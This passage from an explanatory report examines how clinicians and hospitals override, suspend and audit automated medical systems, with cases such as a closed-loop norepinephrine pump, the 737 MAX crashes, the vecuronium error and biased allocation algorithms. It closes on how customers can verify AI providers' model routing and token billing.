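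| Take over a running treatment | A nurse takes control of an automated infusion | A control at the bedside that works immediately | A safe preset rate, then manual dosing |
| Switch off a system | A hospital suspends a faulty sepsis alarm | Authority to act, and a technical means to disable the alarm on every ward | A procedure with enough staff to carry it out |

These controls are not interchangeable. A physician who rejects one bad recommendation protects only that patient, and the system may make the same recommendation for others. Switching off the machine could kill a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug it is delivering.

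Clinicians should be able to refuse an AI's advice easily, but a hospital can discourage them from doing so. The nonprofit Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) recommends that clinicians be able to override any AI alert without an explicit or implicit penalty. Requiring a written reason to refuse an alert, but only one click to accept it, could be an implicit penalty. The guide also recommends that the chief medical officer review overrides, because an alert that most clinicians reject may have the wrong threshold. A system that allocates staff may offer no override, so a nurse who thinks it has understaffed a shift can only complain.

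### Safety features of a closed-loop device

Taking over a running treatment is harder because the patient needs care during the changeover. The FDA's nonbinding guidance on closed-loop systems covers several features that affect how well the changeover goes.

Entrance criteria are the information a device needs before it starts automatic control. A device that manages blood pressure might need a clean signal from the sensor and a list of the other drugs the patient is receiving. Exit criteria are the information the device gives the user about the patient, the treatment and its own state when automatic control ends.

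Limits on treatment protect the patient even when nobody is watching. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider limits on the dose, on how fast it can change, and on the total delivered over time. The total should include any drug the body has not yet responded to, since a controller that does not count it may keep adding more while the last dose is still taking effect. Some limits are minimums, such as the rule that a machine that mixes oxygen with anesthetic gas should never supply less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in air.

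Suppose a device is infusing a drug at 8 micrograms per minute, with a maximum of 30, and a faulty sensor reads too low for three minutes. If the device may raise the rate by only 1 microgram per minute each minute, the rate reaches 11 at most. Without that limit, it could reach 30 almost at once. But the limit also delays the extra drug for a patient who really does start to bleed.

Under the FDA's guidance, an alert that a manufacturer relies on to control a risk should be evaluated as an alarm, even if the screen presents it as a message. The log should record mode changes, user entries and the number of times clinicians intervened. Investigators can use it to work out whether a harmful dose came from the algorithm or from a person.

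When the device detects a fault and enters a fallback mode, nothing should make it harder for the user to take over safely. For example, the user may need access to programming screens that the device normally locks. The FDA asks manufacturers to verify that users can do what the fallback mode requires of them.

### A sensor comes loose

The FDA guidance briefly describes what a drug-delivery device could do if its sensor is disconnected. The following case adds details with illustrative numbers.

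A patient in intensive care has septic shock, a severe infection that has caused a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A closed-loop device infuses norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, and adjusts the rate to keep the average pressure at 65 millimeters of mercury (mmHg). It measures the pressure through a thin tube in an artery at the wrist. As two nurses turn the patient, the sensor cable works loose. The readings are too low for three minutes, so the device raises the rate from 8 to 11 micrograms per minute, and then the signal goes flat.

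A controller that treated the flat pressure signal as a true reading would keep raising the dose, so the device has to recognize a fault. But a flat signal can also mean that the patient's heart has stopped, so the alarm should prompt the nurse to check the patient before the cable.

In the FDA's example, the device alerts the user and switches to an open-loop mode, in which it no longer responds to a sensor and delivers the drug at a predetermined level. Here the physician set that level at 8 when treatment began. The latest rate is 11 because of the false readings, so the device should not continue at that rate, even though doing so would be simpler.

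The nurse now needs four pieces of information, which the guidance says the device should display:

- why it changed modes
- how to fix the problem
- the recent history of the patient's vital signs
- how much drug it delivered while in automatic control

The history helps the nurse see when the readings became unreliable. The amount delivered shows how much support the patient has been needing.

A cuff on the other arm gives a pressure of 56, so the nurse raises the rate to 10 and, on a physician's order, gives extra fluid through a separate line. She then reconnects the cable, and the screen shows 60 and rising.

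Returning to automatic control at this point could be dangerous because the fluid has not had its full effect and the device has no record of it. A controller that responded only to the reading of 60 would add more norepinephrine and push the pressure too high. The FDA says the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given by hand before automatic control resumes, so that the safety limits still hold. To reduce data entry, the device could fill in the rate from its own pump and prompt the nurse only for other drugs and fluids. It should also wait for her to confirm, because the return of a signal does not show that the patient is ready for automatic control.

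The handover is more complicated when two closed loops treat the same patient. The FDA gives the example of a device that controls both blood pressure and depth of anesthesia. Many anesthetics lower blood pressure, so a nurse who takes over the anesthetic also affects the blood pressure that the other loop is still controlling.

### When the controller hides a decline

The patient may also be much sicker than the display suggests when a closed loop hands over control, as with the ventilator that hid a decline by raising the oxygen supply.

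Consider another patient on norepinephrine, whose pressure rises by 2 mmHg for each microgram per minute. If b is what the pressure would be without the drug and u is the infusion rate, the displayed pressure is

P = b + 2u

The target is again 65, and the physician has set a maximum rate of 15.

| Time | Pressure without the drug (b) | Infusion rate (u) | Displayed pressure (P) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
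| Midnight | 55 | 5 | 65 |
| 2 a.m. | 45 | 10 | 65 |
| 4 a.m. | 35 | 15 (maximum) | 65 |
| 5 a.m. | 25 | 15 | 55 |

If the patient declines steadily between these times, a low-pressure alarm set at 60 sounds at about 4:30 a.m. With an ordinary pump fixed at 5 micrograms per minute, it sounds at about 1 a.m. The closed loop keeps the pressure up for those three and a half hours, which is good for the patient, but it also removes the warning that would have brought a physician to the bedside.

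If a nurse takes over at 4 a.m. and sets a modest infusion rate of 5 because the pressure has been normal all night, the pressure will fall to 45. She needs to know the current infusion rate and how it has changed.

The FDA wants a device to warn the user when it is approaching its safe operating limits, or when it has delivered treatment at the maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. In this case the second condition would have arisen only after 4 a.m., whereas an alarm triggered by a doubling of the infusion rate would have sounded at 2 a.m.

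### The time budget

An override succeeds only if people can complete it before the patient comes to harm. The time available has to cover four steps:

t(detect) + t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) < t(harm)

The time a manual override takes to work includes the time for the device to detect the fault and for a person to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and correct the treatment. It also includes any delay before the correction takes effect, as when a patient eats sugar to raise low glucose.

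Suppose the norepinephrine pump stops when it loses the sensor signal, and the patient's blood pressure becomes dangerously low 120 seconds later. The times below are again illustrative.

| Step | Pump stops | Pump continues at preset rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device detects the fault | 10 s | 10 s |
| Nurse notices and reaches the bed | 50 s | 50 s |
| Nurse understands the problem | 40 s | 40 s |
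| Nurse corrects the treatment | 45 s | 45 s |
| **Total** | **145 s** | **145 s** |
| **Time until harm** | **120 s** | **900 s** |
| **Margin** | **25 s too late** | **755 s to spare** |

A clearer message on the screen might cut the time the nurse needs to understand the situation from 40 seconds to 15. The total would then be exactly 120 seconds, which leaves no margin. Continuing at the preset rate helps far more because it gives her another 13 minutes. Even if she were busy with another patient and took five minutes to arrive, she would finish after 395 seconds.

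The preset rate is a safe holding state, but only for a limited time, because the patient's needs keep changing and the device is no longer adjusting to them. The device should therefore show how long it has been in fallback mode and call someone else if the nurse does not respond.

The right holding state depends on the treatment. Stopping norepinephrine suddenly can be fatal, so the pump should usually keep running. An opioid overdose can stop a patient's breathing, so if a device can no longer measure breathing, pausing the drug is usually safer, even though the patient may be in pain. The FDA also says that safe responses differ between patient populations, settings and clinical workflows.

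### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known recent failure of an override happened in aviation. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

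Pilots had two ways to counter MCAS. Thumb switches on the control column moved the stabilizer back, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. A pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor, and the pilots then had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. On earlier 737s, pilots could also interrupt automatic nose-down movement by pulling back on the column, which was the most instinctive response. Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active.

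Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They used the cutout switches, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The next morning's crew did not use the cutout switches. The captain countered MCAS with the thumb switches more than 20 times before he handed over to the first officer, who lost control of the plane.

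By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had told airlines about the cutout procedure. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the first officer called for the cutout switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer. But the plane was flying very fast with its stabilizer tilted far towards nose-down, and the force of the air made the wheel extremely hard to turn. The first officer reported that moving the stabilizer by hand was not working. Flight data indicate that the crew later restored electric power to the stabilizer, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

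Boeing's safety analysis also assumed, unrealistically, that pilots would respond to an unexpected activation within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and had described the result as catastrophic.

Medical overrides can fail in the same ways. A pump might return to automatic control after a nurse corrects it, or require a password that the night staff don't have. A manufacturer might test the override on a stable patient, even though nurses will mostly need it for patients who are deteriorating.

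### Soft stops and hard stops

When a physician orders drugs electronically, the software may intervene, and the physician may override it. By Penn Medicine's definitions, a soft stop only warns the physician, while a hard stop blocks the order.

Clinicians override most soft stops. A 2024 meta-analysis by Felisberto and colleagues found that they overrode about 90% of drug interaction warnings. AHRQ's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that clinicians are especially likely to ignore warnings that seem clinically unimportant.

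Many warnings do not apply to the patient, so a high override rate does not show that clinicians are careless. In a 2018 study of hospital patients, Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 73% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60% of these overrides appropriate, which leaves roughly 29 mistaken overrides for every 100 warnings.

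Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger warning in a randomized trial published in 2010. Patients are much more likely to bleed if they take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. About half of the nearly 2,000 clinicians got a "nearly hard stop", which blocked orders for the combination unless they certified in a deliberately inconvenient way that the patient needed both drugs. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that these clinicians had to call the pharmacy. The other clinicians worked under the hospital's usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened.

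The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of alerts in the near-hard-stop group (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% in the control group (20 of 148). But the university's ethics board halted the trial after six months because the stop had delayed needed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the board had at first rejected the study because the new alert seemed so obviously effective that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

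Penn Medicine said that the delays harmed none of the four patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people".

The near-hard stops succeeded in 111 of 194 cases, compared with about 26 expected at the control group's success rate. The stronger alert therefore prevented about 85 additional orders but caused four known delays, or about one for every 21 additional orders prevented. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many serious bleeds the alert prevented, but the trial's main measure was orders. Some patients need both drugs. About 300 a year still received the combination at two of the university's hospitals, where a pharmacist called the prescriber to discuss each case.

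The choice can be put as a calculation. Let q be the share of blocked orders that are mistakes, H the harm avoided by blocking a mistaken order, and D the harm done by delaying a correct one. Compared with no warning at all, a hard stop reduces harm if

q × H > (1 − q) × D

A hard stop helps when more than about 9% of the orders it blocks are mistakes, if delaying a correct order does a tenth as much harm as letting a mistaken one through. If the two harms are equal, more than half must be mistakes. The best candidates for a hard stop are orders that are never right. Vincristine, a cancer drug given into a vein, is almost always fatal if someone injects it into the fluid around the spinal cord, so software can block that route without exception.

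### The vecuronium error

An override also removes a protection, and the person using it may need another. On December 26, 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was about to have a scan, and a physician had ordered the sedative Versed to calm her. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, typed "VE" into an electronic dispensing cabinet, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam.

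Vaught used the override function, which gave her access to drugs that a pharmacist had not approved for the patient. She typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing. The vial's cap had a warning about a paralyzing agent, and vecuronium is a powder that staff must mix with liquid, while midazolam is already a liquid. Vaught gave the injection and left. Nobody was monitoring Murphey's breathing, and staff found her unresponsive about half an hour later. She died the next day. In 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

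Vaught admitted her error. She also told the state nursing board that staff overrode the cabinets every day and had to do so even to get a bag of fluid. If that is accurate, the same override released both salt water and a drug that stops a patient's breathing, and daily use had made the on-screen warning routine.

Banning overrides for vecuronium would create a new danger, because emergency teams use paralyzing drugs when they put a breathing tube into a patient. Cabinets can instead require extra steps for the drugs that are most dangerous when given by mistake. After the death, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US nonprofit, recommended that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name. The nurse could not have reached vecuronium by typing "VERSE". A hospital can also require staff to answer, at the cabinet, whether someone is ready to support the patient's breathing,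 and to scan a barcode at the bedside. These steps take seconds, and each gives the nurse another chance to catch a mistake.

### Switching off an AI tool across a hospital

When an AI tool fails everywhere it is used at once, staff cannot correct it one patient at a time. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that before launching a tool, health systems now design a way to shut it down.

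KHI's guide lets two officers suspend a tool immediately. The chief medical officer may do so if the tool's performance declines or it endangers patients. The head of information technology may do so for a cybersecurity or technical problem, and must inform the chief medical officer within 24 hours. Permanently retiring a tool in the highest risk category requires the chief medical officer's written authorization. The guide also advises naming backups and filling in every emergency contact, which is very important because neither officer is likely to be in the building overnight.

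Clinicians should hear about a shutdown in much less than 24 hours. If a hospital disables its sepsis alarm without telling the wards, nurses may take the silence to mean nobody has sepsis.

The decision to suspend a tool is easier if the hospital has agreed in advance on what should trigger it. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend setting thresholds for errors, safety events and declining performance before a tool is used, with a plan for pausing it and a named person responsible for each task. For example, a hospital whose sepsis alarm normally flags about 20 patients a day might suspend it if the number stays below 8 or above 50 for two days. Joyce and colleagues add that often no one is clearly accountable for an individual tool.

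The hospital must also decide what staff will use in place of an overridden system. If a software update introduced the fault, returning to the previous version may be enough. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) includes rollback procedures in its advice on recovery. If the fault is older than the update, people have to take over the work, and there may be too few of them.

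The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* reports that WellSpan Health, which has nine hospitals, uses an AI assistant that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. At five minutes each, those calls would take people about 11,700 hours a month, or about 73 full-time staff. If WellSpan turned the assistant off, it could let routine reminders wait, but it would need a list of the patients whose calls are for safety monitoring and enough people to phone them.

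Some clinics have nobody who can take over from an automated system. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software in Tanzania that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis and can run at remote sites without a trained human reader. The paper proposes human override as a basic requirement for such systems. At a site with no reader, switching the software off would stop the screening unless someone could send the X-rays elsewhere.

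Hospitals rehearse losing their electronic records. Houston Methodist, for example, has held quarterly outage drills, most of them on inpatient wards and in emergency departments. Such drills usually cover hours of downtime, while Digital Health Insights' *Would your hospital survive 48 hours without Epic?* (2026) puts the average after a major technical failure or cyberattack at more than four weeks. To prepare for a long outage, Parkview Health in Indiana keeps a separate copy of its patient records that clinicians can open on a phone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*.

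There is much less evidence that hospitals rehearse switching off AI tools. KHI recommends a "practiced fallback" to manual notes for software that listens to appointments and writes the record, but this does not show that staff practice it. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), a report on a meeting of hospital executives, found that most health systems review AI tools carefully before launch but can say little about who checks them 18 months later.

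Rehearsing the loss of AI tools is difficult partly because there are so many of them. CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, tracks 260 active AI tools, according to the AHA. Rehearsing the loss of each one once a year would mean five drills a week. A health system could start with the tools that the Health Sector Coordinating Council would rate as critical, which include AI-controlled ventilators, insulin pumps, and software that manages staffing across a whole organization.

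Hospitals also have AI tools they do not know about, because vendors add AI features to products already in use, and these features can bypass the review committee. KHI therefore recommends a register of every AI tool, including those built into the records system. A hospital should also find out whether it can turn off each added feature separately, because it is unlikely to shut down the whole records system to stop one feature.

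### Requirements that a hospital can test

Each of the cases above suggests a requirement that a manufacturer or hospital can test, in simulation where a real test would endanger patients.

| Requirement | Test | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can take over before harm occurs | Time the night staff from the fault to the correction, and compare the slowest result with the time to harm | Norepinephrine pump that stops |
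| The override works in the conditions that call for it | Have the least experienced user try it on a simulated patient who is already deteriorating | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 |
| A correction stays in force | Override the device, wait, and see whether automatic control returns without confirmation | Lion Air Flight 610 |
| The device takes account of treatment given by hand | Give a simulated drug by hand, reconnect the sensor, and see whether the device asks about it | Loose sensor cable |
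| Staff can see that treatment is increasing | Simulate a slow decline with a steady reading, and record when someone notices | Hidden fall in blood pressure |
| A justified exception gets through quickly | Place a correct but blocked order at 3 a.m. and time its approval | Warfarin trial |
| Dangerous overrides require more than routine ones | Compare the steps for withdrawing a paralyzing drug with those for a bag of fluid | Vecuronium error |
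| Staff can do the work without the tool | Switch it off for a full shift and count the tasks that nobody completes | WellSpan's patient calls |

The FDA already asks for some of this evidence. If a closed-loop device's instructions rely on the user to recognize an unsafe condition and intervene, the manufacturer should show through testing that users can do so. The FDA also suggests that practice sessions include failed automation and missing alarms. Staff will notice a fault sooner when they expect it, so at least some of the simulated faults should come without warning.

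## Who can check a system that rations care and reports on its own rationing?

An allocation system is hard to check because each person who depends on it sees only part of what it does. A patient sees their own share of care, and a nurse sees one ward. A manager may see every ward, but often only through a summary that the system wrote. Staff, lawyers and researchers have still exposed faulty systems, either by pooling what they knew or by obtaining the system's allocation rule and some outside data.

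### What each party can test

Suppose a hospital's software divides nursing hours among the wards and reports each morning that it "allocated all available hours according to need." The report contains four claims: that the software followed its rule, that its inputs were accurate, that the rule is fair, and that it left no available hours unassigned.

| Claim | Patient | Nurse on one ward | Manager with the summary | Evidence that would settle it |
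| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software followed its rule | No, without the rule | For that ward, with the rule and the scores | No, without the inputs | The rule and all the inputs, to repeat the calculation |
| The inputs were true | For their own condition | For patients the nurse has examined | No | A fresh assessment of a sample of patients |
| The rule is fair | No | No | Only if the summary compares groups | Health outcomes for everyone, including those who got nothing |
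| The software held nothing back | No | For that ward's beds and staff | No | A separate count of the whole supply |

Nurses are in the best position to judge the system's inputs, and managers are in the worst. That order is nearly reversed for judging whether the rule is fair, because a nurse who knows 24 patients well cannot tell how it treats the other 500.

Checking that the software held back no nursing hours requires only bookkeeping. If the software reports that it gave 132 hours to each of nine wards, or 1,188 in total, but payroll records show that nurses worked 1,260 hours, someone has to account for the other 72. They may have gone to training or to a reserve for emergencies.

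### A shortage that disappears

Suppose a ward has 24 patients who each need 6 hours of nursing a day. It requires 144 hours and has 132, so it is 12 hours short, and an honest report would put staffing at about 92%. If the software rescores each patient's need at 5.5 hours, the ward requires

24 × 5.5 = 132 hours

and the software can truthfully report full staffing by its own measure. On average, the patients get 5.5 hours either way. But a manager who sees 92% may send another nurse, and a manager who sees 100% will not. An auditor who repeated the calculation would find no mistake in it.

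Software can hide a nursing shortage without anyone intending it to. A vendor might base the score for a patient's need on the nursing hours hospitals have typically provided for similar patients. If those hospitals were short of nurses, the software would treat the hours they provided as the normal level of need.

One nurse would have trouble proving that the scores are too low. Patients vary, and so do nurses' judgments. Suppose the gap between a nurse's assessment and the software's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 hours from patient to patient. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of half an hour, at the usual 5% significance level, nurses would need to assess about

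(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 71 patients

That is nearly three full wards. Nurses could find the gap by combining their assessments, but each nurse alone would only suspect it.

### Staffing software in hospitals

Nurses have reported problems of this kind. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the magazine of the union National Nurses United, describes software from Epic and Oracle that scores how much care patients need. Every four to five hours, the software analyzes nurses' chart entries and predicts the staffing for the next shift. Nurses told Hwang the scores are often too low. One said she teaches patients throughout their stay but gets credit for it only during discharge. Another said the software doesn't count the hours nurses spend preparing and double-checking a child's chemotherapy.

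If the score depends on charting, a staff shortage could also hide the need for more staff. Nurses on a short-staffed ward put patients first and chart late, so the software records less work and may predict that the next shift needs fewer people.

National Nurses United surveyed 2,300 members in early 2024, and about half said their workplace used algorithms to score patients' needs. About two-thirds said the scores did not match their own assessment, and 29% said they could not override the software when they disagreed. In workplaces with software that predicts outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change the score. The union campaigns against such software, and nurses have an interest in higher staffing, so the figures may overstate the problem. Kaiser Permanente, where several of Hwang's nurses work, says it uses AI with human oversight and with patient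 safety in mind, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026).

A score that nobody can interpret also makes complaints harder to support. In Kennedy and Cockerell's *I’m a neurology ICU nurse*, an intensive care nurse recalls that his hospital's new scores ran "on a scale of one to infinity" and did not show whether a patient's need was low, medium or high, so nurses could no longer cite a number to argue that a patient needed a dedicated nurse. At Keck Medicine in Los Angeles, nurses demanded to bargain over a similar system and prepared to picket. Hwang reports that management then issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on the hours of care needed.

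Scheduling software decides or proposes which nurses work which shifts. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) uses focus groups with nurses to examine one such tool, Timpani. The report was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital company in the United States, developed Timpani with the data company Palantir and says more than 130 of its hospitals use it. The report opens with a nurse who spends a week looking for someone able to override the schedule, but she is a composite character, so her story does not show how often this happens. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that nurses in the focus groups said the software had made them work six shifts in a row.

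HCA disputes that the software is in charge. A spokeswoman for one of its hospital groups told 828newsNOW in August 2026 that nurse leaders use Timpani as a resource and that it "does not make scheduling decisions." National Nurses United says the tool removes local managers from staffing decisions. In HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), a director at one hospital says she assured her staff that she would review the schedules herself. The article also states that the software met 98% of nurses' requests for days off.

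That figure is consistent with what the nurses told Wells and Park. A nurse who asks for Sunday off and gets it can still work the six days from Monday to Saturday, and the software would count the request as met. HCA could help show who decides by publishing how often managers change the generated schedule and how often they try to and fail. A low rate of changes alone would be ambiguous, because managers may leave a schedule as it is if it is good or if they have no practical way to alter it. Nurses from HCA hospitals planned to protest in Tampa on December 2, 2026, to demand that the company end its contracts with Palantir, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026).

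### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented unfair allocation rule is the cost-based risk score that Agyei discusses. Many US hospitals used it to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues exposed its racial bias in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race as an input. At the hospital the researchers studied, the program automatically considered patients with scores in the top 3%. The researchers had the scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

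Care for Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm worked as designed, and a vendor that tested only its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. But at the threshold for the program, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year, partly because they had poorer access to care. If the program had selected equally sick patients at equal rates, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those it automatically considered, rather than 17.7%.

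Physicians could also correct the ranking by referring patients with somewhat lower scores, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that these referrals corrected only a small part of the bias.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the result in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they found that a score combining predicted health and predicted cost would reduce the bias by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, and told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it in the state.

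### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In Arkansas, a lawyer found faults in an allocation system by suing the state. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgment to decide how many hours of state-funded home care a disabled or elderly person would receive. The state then had them fill in a long questionnaire, and an algorithm used the answers to set the hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours a week. The algorithm gave her 32, although her condition had not improved.

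Dobbs could see that her hours had fallen but not why, and the nurse who assessed her could not explain it. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, heard from many people with the same complaint and obtained details of the algorithm through lawsuits. The software had applied its own rule incorrectly. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the company that installed it had used a version that did not account for diabetes properly. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and in most cases lowered their hours.

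Some inputs were misleading too. On a question about foot problems, an assessor recorded that a man had none because his foot had been amputated. The answer was literally true, but the algorithm treated him as needing less help.

In May 2018, a state judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm because the state had adopted it without proper public notice. The judge did not have to decide whether the formula was fair. Arkansas switched to a different assessment in 2019, and people who then lost care sued over the notices they received. In 2022, a federal appeals court allowed their claims against state officials to proceed.

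### Covid-19 vaccines at Stanford

Doctors at Stanford's hospital discovered an unfair vaccine allocation rule in December 2020 by counting who had been selected. The hospital used a formula to decide which employees would get the 5,000 doses in its first round of covid-19 vaccine. Only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents (doctors in specialist training) were on the list, although many treated covid-19 patients, while some senior staff working from home were included.

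Eileen Guo and Karen Hao published the formula in MIT Technology Review. It gave points for age and for how common covid-19 was among staff in the same job and department. Residents are mostly young, so they got few points for age. They also rotate between departments, so they had no fixed location to enter in the formula.

A resident left out of the first round would have had no reason to suspect a fault, since most employees were left out too. The residents compared notes, saw that almost none of them had been chosen, and protested in the hospital. Managers blamed the algorithm, but it was a short formula that people had written, and it had worked as written. The hospital apologized and revised the plan within days.

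The residents had advantages that most patients lack. They knew each other, worked in one building and knew how many of them there were. People who get too little home care because of an algorithm may live hundreds of miles apart and never meet.

### Denials of care after a hospital stay

Disputes over private insurance are harder to resolve because the insurer holds most of the data. Many older Americans get their public health insurance through Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for time in a nursing home or rehabilitation center. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used software called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would stay in such a facility by comparing them with earlier patients.

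In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that the company used the software to override physicians and end payment too early. UnitedHealth replied that the software is only a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. That month, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT that naviHealth had told its employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, a person made each decision but had little freedom to depart from the software's prediction.

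The lawsuit alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if 100,000 patients were denied care, about 200 would appeal and 180 would win. The other 99,800 denials might all have been right or all wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. Patients are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the error rate lower among the other denials. But some patients with a strong case are too ill to appeal. Independent physicians could produce a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of the denials nobody appealed.

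A US Senate subcommittee obtained more of the data and reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The increase does not show how many denials were wrong or whether the software caused them.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let the plaintiffs pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The ruling decided only that the case could go forward. Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over the same software. If the companies have to hand over internal documents in these cases, the records could show how often employees departed from the predicted length of stay and what happened to those who did.

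### When the system rations its own effort

AI systems also ration computation. A service may send easy questions to a smaller, cheaper model and hard ones to a larger model. It may also read only part of a long record, or vary how much computation it uses before answering. The customer usually has to rely on the provider's account of these choices.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a component called a router chose which version of the model answered each question. The router failed for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Users had noticed worse answers but could not see which version had produced them.

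Providers may also fail to notice faults in their own systems. Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 that a routing error had sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of that model's requests. The company's own tests had not clearly revealed the problem, and finding the cause took weeks.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried to detect substituted models from the outside. They repeatedly put the same questions to commercial services and to an authentic copy of the model each service offered, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the version Meta had released. The method needs an authentic copy, which a customer can get for Llama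 but not for a model its developer keeps private.

A provider could make a substitute model harder to detect by using a compressed copy of the original or by substituting it for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based on the text of the answers struggle in both cases. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of leading models and identified 17 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. In tests of three of these services, the model failed an identity check 45.83% of the time.

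A hospital could instead watch whether accuracy falls, but that takes many cases. Suppose the model it pays for is right 90% of the time, a cheaper model is right 80% of the time, and the provider sends a fifth of the cases to the cheaper one. Overall accuracy is then

(0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 80%) = 88%

The hospital would need about 1,850 cases with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that two-point drop, and the provider may have changed the model again by the time the hospital has collected them.

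The amount of computation is even harder to verify. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and many charge for each one. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning that the provider bills for but does not show. If an invoice lists 4,000 tokens and the customer received 300, nobody outside the company can count the other 3,700. Even the count for visible text can be hard to check, because software can split the same sentence into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco et al., 2025) shows that a provider could exploit this to report more tokens than the model produced without arousing suspicion. *CoIn* (Sun et al., 2025) proposes a way to check hidden token counts, but the method needs the provider's cooperation.

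These studies tested general-purpose services, so any application to medicine is an inference. But a hospital product built on such a service has the same gap. If a chart has 60 notes of 1,500 tokens each, and the product passes only the newest 45,000 tokens to the model, the model receives only the newest 30 notes. The records software may log that the product opened all 60, even though a drug reaction described in the twelfth-oldest note never reached the model.

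A product that adjusts how much computation it uses for each patient is also an allocation system. Suppose it uses more for patients with long charts because their cases seem more complicated. People who have had little access to care tend to have short charts, so they would get less computation, for much the same reason that Black patients got lower scores from the cost-based algorithm. No one appears to have measured whether medical products do this, and a hospital could not find out without the provider's records.

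### The case for written rules

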